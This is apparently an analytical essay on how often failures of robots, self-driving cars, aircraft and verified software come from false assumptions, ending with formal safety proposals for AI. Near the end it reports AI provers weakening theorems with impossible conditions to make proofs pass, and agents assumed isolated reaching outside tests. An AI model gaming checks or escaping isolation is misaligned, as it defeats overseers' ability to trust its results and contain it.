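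No robot in these six cases was confirmed to have moved against its program, but this is weaker evidence against controller faults than it seems. Unlike investigators of self-driving cars, workplace inspectors mostly check whether the employer followed safety rules, so they are more likely to find a missing lockout than a software error. Many accidents also have almost no public description. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* lists them under titles such as "Employee Incurs Multiple Injuries When Struck By Robot", which don't give enough detail to assign a code.

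### Robots without a fence

Collaborative applications give up the empty-cell assumption, because people are supposed to be within reach. OSHA describes three main ways to protect them, which designers can combine:

- **Speed and separation monitoring.** Sensors detect people nearby. The robot slows as someone approaches and stops before they can touch it.
- **Power and force limiting.** The robot may touch people, but its speed and force are low enough not to injure them. The limits distinguish a brief bump, after which the person can move away, from trapping a body part against something solid. Designers must still prevent contact with the face, temples and throat.
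- **Hand guiding.** The robot moves only while a worker steers it and holds down a control.

Each method relies on its own assumptions. Designers of a robot that stops when a person approaches no longer have to assume that nobody is there, but they do have to assume how fast people move. For example, if a robot arm moves towards a person at 1 m/s, takes 0.1 s to react and then brakes to a stop in 0.4 s, it travels 0.1 m before braking and 0.2 m while braking. A person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 0.8 m in the same half second, so the robot must start reacting when they are at least 1.1 m apart. A person running at 3 m/s from that distance would meet the arm after about 0.29 s, while it is still moving at roughly 0.5 m/s.

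Force limits depend on what the robot is holding. A push that is harmless from a padded gripper can cut someone if the gripper is holding sheet metal. OSHA therefore advises a separate risk assessment for each application, even when the robots are identical. Changing the tool or part can make the old assessment wrong, like the changes after commissioning in HSE's study of industrial control systems.

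ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, adopted the same approach more fully in its 2025 edition. The new edition incorporates the contact limits from a separate technical specification published in 2016. It applies the word "collaborative" to applications rather than robots, since the same arm can be safe in one task and dangerous in another. It also makes the requirements for safety functions more explicit and adds cybersecurity requirements, because an intruder who can change a robot's settings could remove its speed limit.

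These methods move responsibility from the worker to the machine. If a sensor fails to detect an approaching worker, the failure is coded the same way as a car missing a pedestrian, and no lockout procedure is involved. It is not yet clear how often this happens. Suresh and colleagues found that robot claims in Ohio fell by 51 per cent over the 20 years and suggest that better standards helped. But they could not calculate a rate because they had no reliable count of workers, and their "collaborative" category includes robots both with and without these protections.

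### Assumptions and blame

The code records whether a better controller could have prevented a death. A controller with no information about people could not have prevented most of these deaths. Describing them as violated assumptions neither excuses employers who neglected lockout nor blames the workers who died. Someone was still responsible for making the assumption true, and for a fenced robot that is largely the employer.

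Courts and regulators already accept that a company can be at fault for relying on such assumptions. Prodomax argued that it was not liable because Holbrook had misused the line. The US District Court for the Western District of Michigan rejected that defence, reasoning that Prodomax had built walls to stop people climbing between zones and so had foreseen that they might. The court did not decide whether the design was defective, and the judge allowed that the line might have been as safe as anyone could reasonably expect.

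The penalties vary widely. State regulators proposed fining Holbrook's employer $7,000, according to CBS News' *Company faces fine over worker's death by robot*. In another Michigan case, a worker died when a colleague started a machine that someone had left in automatic mode. Michigan Public (2015) reports that inspectors found 55 safety violations at the company, including a failure to enforce lockout, and that the fine was the state's largest for a workplace death in a decade.

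The objection has force when a company relies on lockout because it is cheaper than changing the design. OSHA ranks procedures and training below design changes and physical guards because they work only if people follow them every time. In the Association for Advancing Automation's *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine*, a specialist says that "nobody can agree on what lockout/tagout actually is" or when employers must use it. An employer who assumes that workers will lock out the robot therefore has to specify which tasks require it, including the two-minute job of freeing a jammed part.

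## What share of failures came from false assumptions

The table below gives the results of the proof test for every record with enough detail to code. Each cell shows the result for the narrow boundary first and the wide boundary second. The undetermined column includes cases that could be either a broken guarantee or a wrong requirement. Wrong requirements account for the remainder up to 100 per cent, apart from rounding.

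| Record | Events | Violated assumption | Broken guarantee | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified servers (Fonseca and colleagues) | 11 bugs | 100% / 0% | 0% / 73% | 0% / 27% |
| CompCert compiler (Yang and colleagues) | 6 bugs | 100% / 0% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Self-driving car crashes | 8 causes | 75% / 50% | 0% / 25% | 0% / 0% |
| Disengagements, 2022 and 2023 (Khan and colleagues) | 14,778 reports | 51% / 1% | 11% / 78% | 38% / 21% |
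| Robotaxi recalls | 10 recalls | 60% / 20% | 0% / 40% | 40% / 40% |
| Automated aircraft | 8 causes | 63% / 38% | 13% / 50% | 13% / 0% |
| Aerospace software (Prokop) | 55 incidents | – | about 18% / – | about 82% / – |
| Industrial control systems (HSE) | 34 incidents | about 21% / – | 15% / – | 65% / – |
| Industrial robots | 6 cases | 83% / 17% | 0% / 50% | 17% / 33% |

In the wide figures for recalls, the other mispredictions and the utility pole count as the car's own failures, so only the towed pickup and the police officer count as violated assumptions.

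When the controller is defined narrowly, violated assumptions account for more than half of the failures in seven of the nine records, even if every undetermined case had another cause. The margin is thin for disengagements, where the share falls to 27 per cent if prediction counts as part of the controller. In the NASA and HSE records, too many cases are undetermined to tell whether violated assumptions caused most of the failures.

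The hypothesis mostly fails on the wide boundary. Violated assumptions outnumber broken guarantees only in the crash investigations, and their share of disengagements drops from 51 per cent to 1 per cent.

The case studies of cars, aircraft and robots contain 22 causes. Sixteen are violated assumptions under the narrow boundary, or 12 without the contested and probable codes. Eight remain under the wide boundary, and all eight concern people: a test operator, a Tesla driver, three flight crews, a worker under a forklift and two pedestrians. This is partly because the wide boundary leaves little outside the machine except people, roads and weather. But even in the Air France accident, which began with ice, the failed assumption was about the crew.

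The records also differ most under the wide boundary, which attributes 50 per cent of crashes but 1 per cent of disengagements to false assumptions. One reason is that human drivers started most of the disengagements. They could do so only because they were watching the road, so those reports leave out driver inattention, the failure that mattered most in Tempe and Williston.

### What a better controller does to the share

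Eliminating every broken guarantee raises the share of failures caused by false assumptions to 100 per cent, as in the fleet example, but eliminating only some also raises it. Suppose a machine fails 20 times per million hours, ten times from controller faults and ten from false assumptions. If a proof then removes nine of the controller failures, the total falls by 45 per cent to 11, but the share caused by false assumptions rises from 50 per cent to 10/11, or 91 per cent.

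More generally, let *a* be the rate of failures from false assumptions, *g* the rate from controller faults, and *p* the fraction of controller faults that the proof removes:

share = a / (a + (1 − p)g)

The share rises with *p* for any positive *a* and *g*, so a high share can be a sign that verification works, as it probably is for the verified servers. A machine with a low share can still fail often. For example, a machine with 100 controller faults and ten false assumptions per million hours has a share of only 9 per cent, but it fails ten times as often as the machine with the proof.

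The share is more useful for deciding what to fix next. Before the proof, a perfect controller could have prevented only half the failures. After the proof, removing the last controller fault would prevent 9 per cent of the remaining failures, while halving the false assumptions would prevent 45 per cent.

### Whether analysts agree

*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) used the Tempe crash to test how consistently people analyse accidents. Thirty safety practitioners analysed the crash with three methods, then repeated the analysis four weeks later. AcciMap arranges the causes by level of the wider system and draws links between them, STAMP-CAST classifies them as failures of control or feedback, and AcciNet attaches them to tasks. The researchers supplied the list of causes, so the practitioners did not have to identify any themselves.

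They then compared ten of the practitioners with one another. The median hit rate, the proportion of one person's choices that another person also made, was 57 per cent for STAMP-CAST and 42 per cent for each of the other methods, below the 80 per cent the researchers had set as acceptable. After four weeks, the practitioners repeated on average only about 55 per cent of their own choices.

Most of them were new to the methods and had an hour for each analysis, so professional investigators may do better. But investigators also have to decide how many causes there are, which seems to be harder than categorizing them. *The nature and causes of unintended events reported at ten emergency departments* reports agreement on hospital incidents as kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Kappa was 0.70 for the main category of a cause but 0.45 for the number of causes.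 If accidents involving machines are similar, the denominator of a share like "six of eight causes" is less reliable than the category assigned to each cause.

Agreement figures can also make a method look more reliable than it is. *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, by Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, reviewed 14 papers on a widely used scheme for coding human error and found that most reported acceptable agreement. Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, objected that only six of the papers had specifically tested agreement between analysts, and that five of those found the scheme unreliable. In three of them, the overall figure looked good because analysts got credit for rejecting codes that plainly did not apply.

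Agreement between analysts can look high because it includes the codes that neither of them chose. The US military's version of the scheme has 147 detailed codes. If two analysts each choose three codes and have none in common, they still agree on the other 141, or 96 per cent. Shappell replied that the military had added those codes itself, and that trained analysts can apply the scheme's 19 broad categories reliably. Both sides could be right, which is an argument for using few codes.

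Raters using a small set of codes can still differ in strictness. In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) had two engineers judge AI-written explanations of 12 incidents involving Volvo's driverless mining trucks. Both engineers knew the eventual fix and used the same written scale. One accepted an explanation in nine incidents and the other in four. The stricter engineer accepted nothing that the other had rejected, so the gap came from a difference in strictness.

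Adding more cases does not correct systematic miscoding. If the true share of violated assumptions is 50 per cent, and an analyst miscodes two in five broken guarantees as violated assumptions but never the reverse, the reported share will be about 70 per cent. Errors in both directions pull a high share towards the middle. If the analyst miscodes one in five cases of each type, a true share of 91 per cent would be reported as about 75 per cent. The codes in the table have not been tested for such errors, and a stricter analyst could change the small case-study rows considerably.

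### Hindsight and company reports

After an accident, almost any surprise can look like something the designers had assumed would not happen. In 2007, F-22 fighters on their first deployment lost navigation and communication when their computers crashed at the International Date Line. Probably nobody had thought about the line, although the failure could be coded as a false assumption that the aircraft would never cross it. A proof that the software worked at every longitude would have exposed the problem, so "broken guarantee" is arguably the better code. Prokop doubts that engineers would have written a requirement about the date line in advance, and suggests that realistic testing might have been a better way to find the error.

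An early theory about the cause can also mislead an analyst. One of the Volvo trucks stopped at the edge of a ramp with a dangerous drop, and in some repeated runs it drove onto the edge. The person who reported this blamed the speed control. The actual cause was that the software searched for impassable terrain only below a certain speed, and the truck had briefly gone faster. An AI agent that saw the reporter's theory followed it in all three explanations, while another that had not seen it found the actual cause. The difference would change how an analyst classifies the failure. On the narrow boundary, faulty speed control is a broken guarantee, but a controller that receives no warning of the edge is probably working from a violated assumption.

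If such theories are hidden from every agent, they may all miss a good explanation. In another incident, only the agent assigned to check the reporter's theory found the explanation that both engineers gave the top score. Seegers and colleagues therefore give the theory to one agent and withhold it from the rest.

Companies write many of the reports themselves, and a company facing a lawsuit benefits if the cause lies outside its product. Prodomax, for example, blamed Wanda Holbrook's death on her climbing over a wall. Companies would also rather blame a reckless road user than their own car's predictions. These incentives probably inflate the share of failures attributed to false assumptions. Recalls may have the opposite effect, because a company has to name a defect it can remedy, and for a robotaxi the easiest remedy is usually a software update. The net effect is unknown, and outsiders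 can rarely check it because companies keep the underlying data confidential.

### Whether the claim is empty

A critic could accept every number in the table and still object that the hypothesis is trivially true. For any machine S and requirement R, let A be the statement "nothing will happen that makes S violate R". R follows from A and S, and whenever S violates R, A was false. By this reasoning, false assumptions cause every such failure of every machine, however bad its controller.

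The same can be done with other causes. Leveson, in a column for Communications of the ACM, writes that none of the hundreds of software-related accidents seen in 40 years came from wrongly implementing correct, complete and safe requirements. When other people blame the software's logic, Leveson always finds that the flaw stems from inadequate requirements. This claim depends heavily on the word "complete", so it is open to the objection about hindsight that Johnson and Holloway raised. The column also says that accidents most often occur when a controller's model of the process it controls is wrong, and that accidents occur when assumptions made during development do not hold. A single accident can therefore be described as a case of inadequate requirements, a wrong process model or a false assumption.

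Under the proof test, a bug in the controller is a broken guarantee even if somebody assumed the code was right, which answers the crudest version of the objection. But an analyst working after the event can still choose where to draw the boundary and what the requirement was, as with the Qantas filter.

The hypothesis can be tested only if someone specifies the assumptions, the requirement and the boundary before the event. A machine that fails while every listed assumption is true then counts against it. A failure caused by something missing from the list should go in a separate category. Counting unwritten assumptions is sensible for learning from an accident, but it makes the hypothesis too easy to confirm.

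Of the eight causes that are violated assumptions on both boundaries, at least four meet this stricter standard, because people had stated the expectations or built them into procedures beforehand. Uber expected its operator to supervise the car, Tesla expected drivers to watch the road, Boeing expected pilots to respond promptly, and the forklift's manufacturer expected workers to press the emergency stop. The assumptions about jaywalkers and about a collision in the next lane are weaker evidence because they come from analysis after the crash. The evidence is therefore stronger for assumptions about people who work with the machine than for assumptions about other people it encounters.

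### Replaying a failure

A simulator can sometimes answer the questions in the proof test by running the event again with one thing changed. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *ROCAS*, developed a method for self-driving software:

1. It recreates the accident from the recorded positions of the car and everything around it.
2. It looks for the smallest change to the surroundings that prevents the accident, leaving the car's settings alone.
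3. It compares the messages between software modules in the two runs to find the module that diverged first.
4. It restores the original surroundings and looks for the smallest change to that module's settings that prevents the accident. The car must behave almost identically until shortly before the accident, since otherwise keeping it parked would count as a solution.

One study tested whether changes to the surroundings or the settings would prevent 144 simulated accidents of 12 types, involving Baidu's Apollo software and a research system called LAV. Changing the surroundings prevented all 12 types. Changing the settings prevented ten types, which account for 137 of the accidents.

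In one type of failure, Apollo hit a car moving at 0.98 m/s because it treated anything slower than 0.99 m/s as stationary. The collision disappears if the other car moves at 1.2 m/s or if the threshold is lowered to 0.5 m/s, so the replay doesn't settle whether to blame a false assumption about slow cars or a badly chosen setting. The settings that the method found do seem to be real improvements, because they led to more completed missions than the original settings in a further 200 test cases.

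Planning was the first module to diverge in accident types covering 89 of the 144 accidents, prediction in types covering 41, and perception in types covering 14. On the narrow boundary, this suggests a fault in the controller or its requirements in 62 per cent of cases, the reverse of what most of the real-world records suggest. Researchers' testing tools generated these accidents, so the mix reflects what those tools look for. Still, it shows that violated assumptions are not always the majority when the narrow boundary is used.

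*MoDitector* (2025) comes closer to applying the narrow boundary mechanically. Its testing method checks the planned path against the objects that the perception and prediction modules reported, not the objects actually present. Steering into a pedestrian therefore counts as a planner error only if those modules reported the pedestrian. Checking a module's output alone is less informative because, as *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) points out, two different faults can trigger the same alarm.

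It takes more than one replay to explain an accident with several causes. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes conditions that are enough to reproduce a failure from changes that are needed to avoid it. In its example, a simulated car crashes on a track with several obstacles. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 together are enough to cause the crash, and so are 1, 5 and 6, so removing obstacle 3 alone doesn't prevent that crash, but removing 1 and 3 together does.

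A false assumption and a controller fault may each be enough to cause the same accident. Correcting only one will then not prevent it, and an analyst who tests them separately will wrongly conclude that neither caused it. Yaacov and colleagues also count a failure as avoided when the car no longer fails in the same way, so a different crash may have taken its place.

### A study that could settle the question

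A convincing study would combine these methods and would have to begin before the failures happened:

1. The operator of a fleet gives an independent body its requirements, its list of assumptions and a drawing of both boundaries. Nobody can change them afterwards without starting a new version.
2. The fleet logs every failure above a fixed severity and the distance driven. Wherever possible, it also logs when a listed assumption was false but nothing went wrong.
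3. The independent body draws a random sample of the failures. At least two analysts code each one without seeing the company's explanation or each other's codes.
4. Engineers replay each failure with a controller that meets its requirement, then with the listed assumptions made true, and then with both changes.
5. The body publishes failures per million miles alongside the shares, and the analysts' level of agreement.

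The replays would be read as follows:

| Corrected controller | True assumptions | Both changes | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents failure | Does not | Prevents failure | Broken guarantee |
| Does not | Prevents failure | Prevents failure | Violated assumption |
| Prevents failure | Prevents failure | Prevents failure | Both contributed, and the failure needed both |
| Does not | Does not | Prevents failure | Both contributed, and either was enough |
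| Does not | Does not | Does not | Wrong requirement or unlisted assumption |

A sample of about 385 independent failures would be enough to estimate a share near 50 per cent to within five percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. That is roughly a quarter of the 1,493 automated-vehicle crashes that Wiacek classified for NHTSA. The obstacle is getting access to the company's logs and software, which are needed to replay a crash.

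The narrow half of the study would also be impossible for cars with end-to-end systems, in which a single learned model turns sensor data into driving commands. These cars have no separate controller to draw the narrow boundary around, so only the wide boundary applies. Feng and colleagues note that their method can find what triggered an accident in such a system, but not which module was responsible.

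## What formal safety claims for vehicles and AI take for granted

A fair test of how often failures come from false assumptions requires a list of assumptions written before the failures happened. Formal safety claims are a good source, because a complete proof has to include the assumptions it relies on. Two well-known claims about vehicles cover cars following one another and airliners on course to collide. Some researchers want guarantees of the same form for AI systems in general, which would require assumptions about far more than how brakes and pilots behave.

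### The safe following distance

No car can guarantee that it will never be in a crash. On a busy motorway, it cannot stop the cars on every side from hitting it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, therefore chose a weaker requirement, that the car never causes a crash. Their rules, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turn the legal idea of reasonable care into formulas. The central one gives the smallest safe gap between a car and the one in front. In simplified notation:

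gap = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/2b − u²/2B

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake. The third is the distance it then needs to stop, and the last is the front car's stopping distance. If the result is negative, the formula sets the gap to zero.

| Symbol | Meaning | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| v | Speed of the rear car | The car measures its own speed correctly |
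| u | Speed of the front car | The sensors measure it correctly, and the front car is not rolling backwards |
| t | Response time | The rear car always starts braking within this time |
| a | Hardest acceleration of the rear car during the response time | Nothing makes it accelerate harder |
| b | Weakest braking of the rear car afterwards | Its brakes, its tyres and the road always allow at least this much |
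| B | Hardest braking of the front car | The front car never slows down more sharply |

The proof starts from a safe moment. When the gap first becomes too small, the rear car has t seconds to react, and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula makes the gap long enough for the car to do this without a collision, so it reaches another safe moment and the argument repeats. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a machine-checked proof of the same result for driving along a lane.

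The required gap depends enormously on the two braking values. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, calculated it for two cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 s and acceleration of up to 0.3g, where g is 9.8 m/s². Some of their results, in metres, are:

| Rear car brakes at no less than | Front car brakes at up to 0.7g | Front car brakes at up to 1g | No limit on the front car |
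|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6g | 26.9 | 40.5 | 72.4 |
| 0.3g | 86.4 | 100.1 | 131.9 |
| 0.05g | 681.7 | 695.3 | 727.2 |

Suppose a car keeps a gap of 26.9 m because it assumes the car ahead will brake at no more than 0.7g. If the car ahead brakes at 1g, the two cars collide at about 12.7 m/s in the formula's worst case. The rear car has followed every rule, so the collision counts as a violated assumption under both boundaries.

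Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the safety proof fails if the car ahead brakes harder than the assumed maximum, B, and that a car cannot know how hard the one ahead is able to brake. Vehicles exceed a higher B less often, but it makes the car leave larger gaps. With no limit, the car has to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. They want regulators to set the values, because each value decides what a driver may assume about other people.

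### Friction, slopes and a missing condition

Intel, which owned Mobileye, the company behind RSS, paid for the research by Koopman and colleagues and employed one of them, Weast. They confirmed the formula for common situations but objected that b and B are not fixed properties of a car.

Grip depends on the tyres and the road surface. On flat ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, a car can brake at 0.1g and needs about 320 m to stop from 25 m/s. On a 6 per cent downhill slope, gravity cancels more than half of that braking, and the distance grows to about 800 m. On a downhill slope steeper than 10 per cent, the car cannot stop on that ice. Curves also reduce braking, because the tyres use some of their grip to turn the car.

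Two cars on the same road can have different grip, so measuring the average isn't enough. The front car may brake on a cleared wheel track while the rear car, slightly to one side, is on ice. The front car may also have better brakes than the originals, or hit a boulder and stop faster than it could by braking.

The formula can also give too small a gap when the rear car can brake harder than the front car. If the front car can brake at only 0.3g and the rear car at 1g, the formula allows a gap of zero at 25 m/s, because the rear car would stop well short of the front car's final position. But the rear car may still be accelerating when the front car starts to brake, so it needs a gap of about 1.4 m to avoid a collision while both are moving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state in the middle of their proof that the rear car brakes less sharply than the front one, but they leave this condition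 out of the result that other engineers would use. Koopman and colleagues added a second formula for cases where the rear car brakes harder.

They dealt with the uncertainty about grip by dividing the operational design domain into many small regions, each with strict limits. One might cover a flat, dry motorway at 54 to 56 mph, and another an icy hill. Engineers can prove a safe gap for each region separately, so a car does not have to leave a 700 m gap on a summer day. The car must then use the weather, the map and its own sensors to select the right region.

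Koopman and colleagues admit that this can look like moving the uncertainty somewhere else. That is largely true, but the move helps because an engineer can ask whether the car is in the region it has selected instead of doubting every number in the formula. A runtime monitor can check some of the answer. For example, the car could test its brakes occasionally or switch to a cautious region before crossing a bridge in near-freezing weather. The approach would still fail on a patch of ice that nobody can detect until the tyres slide.

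### People the car cannot see

RSS also has rules about people and vehicles hidden from view. A car that prepared for a child behind every parked vehicle could hardly move, so the rules let it make "reasonable assumptions". It may assume that a hidden pedestrian will not suddenly run into its path, and that someone waiting at a red light will stay on the pavement. If that person steps out while the car still has room to stop, it must brake. If there is no room, the car hits the person but is not responsible under the rules.

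A car could follow these rules perfectly and still hit someone like the girl in Santa Monica. The guarantee would still hold if the requirement is that the car never causes a crash, but the same event would count as a violated assumption if the requirement is that the car does not hit people. The weaker requirement, never causing a crash, makes the proof possible, but a passenger who hears that a car is provably safe will probably think it does not hit people.

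The sensing half of the claim depends on a different assumption, that separate subsystems make errors independently. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for no more than one death in a billion hours of driving, and argue that about 100,000 hours of recorded data are enough to check the sensing because separate subsystems can each detect an object. If two subsystems each made a dangerous error once in 100,000 hours, and their errors were independent, both would fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But if just one in a thousand of the first subsystem's errors came from something that also defeated the second, such as thick fog, both would fail once in 100 million hours, ten times the target rate.

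### Advice to pilots in ACAS X

ACAS X, the successor to the system on the aircraft at Überlingen, selects its advice from a large table, which its developers calculated by weighing the risk of a collision against the drawbacks of unnecessary alarms. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) worked out the positions and speeds from which each type of advice would prevent a near-collision, and proved that result with a theorem prover. They defined a near-collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. They did not try to prove the whole table safe.

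The proof makes these assumptions:

- The pilot starts to follow the advice within a fixed time.
- The pilot then changes the aircraft's vertical speed at no less than a fixed rate until it reaches the advised speed.
- Both aircraft fly straight at a constant horizontal speed.
- The intruder, meaning the other aircraft, keeps its vertical speed constant.

For example, suppose two aircraft will cross at the same height in 20 seconds, and the system tells one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. If the pilot responds after 5 seconds and pulls up at a quarter of g, that aircraft will be about 336 feet above the other when they cross. If the pilot takes 15 seconds to respond, the gap will be only about 86 feet, which counts as a near-collision. If the other aircraft starts to climb too, even a prompt response may not be enough.

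Jeannin and colleagues then compared the positions they had proved safe with the advice from the version of ACAS X under development. They found conflicts, where the advice could lead to a near-collision even though everyone behaved as assumed. Not every conflict is dangerous, because ACAS X can change its advice a few seconds later, and the researchers later extended their proof to cover follow-up advice. If no later advice could resolve a conflict, the guarantee would be broken, or the requirement would be wrong if the developers only required near-collisions to be rare.

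Comparing the table with a theorem can reveal such failures before they cause an accident, but it could not have prevented the Überlingen collision, where the advice was correct.

### The same form for AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to build AI systems around three components:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world.
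- A **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof, which other people can check, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

In Rushby's theorem, the world model supplies the assumptions, the specification is the requirement R, and the AI is S. The result may be probabilistic, such as a limit on how often the AI will cause harm.

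Suppose an AI chooses insulin doses. The world model would describe how insulin, food and exercise change a patient's blood sugar, and the specification would set a lower limit for blood sugar. The verifier would have to prove that the AI's doses almost never take a patient below that limit. If a patient has an undiagnosed kidney problem that makes insulin last longer, the world model is wrong for that patient, and the proof does not apply to them.

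In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) describe a more ambitious programme. They argue that proof is the only way to control an AI more capable than people, because no intelligence can do what is mathematically impossible. AI systems would search for the proofs, and a program short and simple enough for people to understand would check them. Researchers would convert what a neural network has learned into ordinary code and prove properties of that code. Special hardware would run only programs that have the required proof.

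In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark demonstrates one step of the process on a toy example. A neural network learned to add numbers, an automated tool turned the network's method into Python code, and researchers proved that the code adds any numbers correctly. Tegmark also wants the law to ban general AI that lacks quantitative safety bounds, much as it bans the sale of drugs that lack them.

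The addition example is encouraging, but addition has an exact definition, so the proof needs no model of the world outside the computer. Proving that an AI will not injure anyone requires such a model, which is the hardest part of the proposal.

### Whether anyone can write the world model

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) makes this its main objection. Formal verification derives results from complete sets of rules, and physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like them. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions, which would be very hard to collect. Dickson says engineers have known about these limits for decades, and finds it puzzling that leading advocates of verified AI have mostly dismissed them.

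In another talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the speaker applies the objection to biology. Some proposals would need a model of the human body so detailed that the speaker compares it to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Robotics has a milder version of the problem. *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods* (Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock, 2019) describes a "reality gap" between robots and models of them, and points out that more detailed models are harder to analyse.

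The objection is too strong if it means that every guarantee needs a complete science. The stopping-distance example needed only a lower limit on the road's grip, not a theory of rubber, and RSS works the same way. An engineer can often replace an exact model with a cautious limit if the car drives more slowly or keeps a larger gap. But nobody knows how to set such a limit for everything an AI with access to laboratories, markets and millions of people might cause.

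A short calculation shows how much depends on the world model. Let *e* be the probability of harm that the verifier has proved if the model is right, and *q* the probability that the model is wrong in some way that matters. Then:

probability of harm ≤ *e* + *q*

If *e* is one in a million and *q* is 1 per cent, the limit is about 1 per cent. A better proof that reduced *e* to one in a billion would leave the limit at about 1 per cent. The true risk may be much lower, since a wrong model does not always lead to harm, but the proof cannot establish that.

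Omohundro, a proponent of formal methods, agrees with most of Dickson's specific points in a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* but draws a different conclusion. The slow adoption of formal methods is some evidence of big challenges, but Omohundro expects much more powerful adversaries and more mathematically capable AI within a decade. That is a good argument for trying, though stronger adversaries do not make an accurate world model easier to write. Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection more directly by letting the world model include its own uncertainty. This helps with known gaps in knowledge, such as how quickly a patient absorbs insulin, but not with a factor nobody has thought of, as with the calculation for the Qantas filter.

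Another approach is to verify less of the system. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a car in which an unverified controller drives while the RSS gap is safe, and a simple, verified controller takes over when the gap becomes too small. The proof then needs a model of the braking manoeuvre, but not of everything the unverified controller might do.

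The UK's Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed for the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is based on a similar idea. The agency set aside £59 million for the programme. The plan was to build a "gatekeeper" that uses a world model and a specification to check what a more capable AI proposes to do in a particular application. Restricting the application should make the world model more manageable, as the small regions do for a car.

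The largest results of 2026 are proofs about ordinary software, whose "world" is a processor and an operating system. People designed both, so they can be described exactly.

### Proof is becoming cheap

Formal verification used to be too expensive for most software. Experts took years to prove that the operating system kernel seL4, which has only about 8,700 lines of C, matches its specification. In *Prediction*, published in December 2025, Kleppmann expected AI to change this because a small proof checker would reject any invalid proof an AI wrote. Less than a year later, Keles wrote in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) that AI had already made the method mainstream.

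The clearest evidence is Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Anthropic and a company called Theorem used Claude, Anthropic's AI, to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The researchers turned existing fuzz tests into specifications, and Claude proved that each program would pass for every permitted input, not only those a fuzzer had tried. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs contain about 180 million lines, and the work uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

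The proofs concern compiled code, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct, but they do depend on other assumptions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the inputs must be smaller than 64 MB, and that the program runs in a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Some of the proofs cover only single-threaded programs. With a larger file, a second thread or an error in the model, the theorem would no longer apply. Nor would it apply to a different type of processor, because compiling the same library for it produces different instructions. The theorem also covers only crashes, so a program that satisfies it can still give the wrong answer.

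Other groups have extended the method to more common processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete Linux program for x86, the type of processor in most servers. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI to verify important security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, as described in *AlphaProof Code*. Their proof has about 6.5 million lines and relies on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust, which would fill 520 pages at 50 lines a page.

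### What cheaper proof does to the balance

Easier proofs raise the share of failures that come from false assumptions, because they remove controller faults. But they can also let people prove some of what was previously assumed. For example, an AI could now attempt to verify the connecting code that contained most of the bugs in the three verified servers. If it succeeded, that code would move from the list of assumptions into S.

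Making proofs easier to produce helps only where someone can write an exact specification. No one has defined what counts as a pedestrian in terms of camera pixels, so easier proofs would not let anyone prove that a car will detect one. Nor would any proof have made the pilots of the 737 MAX respond as Boeing expected. Easier proofs can remove mainly assumptions about software, leaving those about sensors, roads and people.

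Automated proof can also add false assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) wrote *The proof is in the spec* for a company that sells verification, but their examples are easy to check. In one, an AI had to translate a deliberately wrong step into formal language: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The AI added a condition that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the theorem applies to nothing, and a proof checker will accept the false result.

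The checker would also accept a safety guarantee whose assumptions are impossible. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an AI rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken the theorem instead of finding the bug. They also describe a test in which Claude had to write a formal model of Etcd, which uses the Raft protocol. Claude essentially reproduced the model from the original Raft paper. That model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. A proof about it would have assumed that Etcd followed the paper, and implementations of Raft often do not.

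For AI systems, one of the most important assumptions is isolation. Developers testing a potentially dangerous AI often assume that it cannot affect anything outside the test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that AI agents assumed to be isolated were not. If proofs became easier to produce, they could help verify the software that enforces isolation, but they would cover only the connections included in the model.

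## How to write an assumption that can be checked

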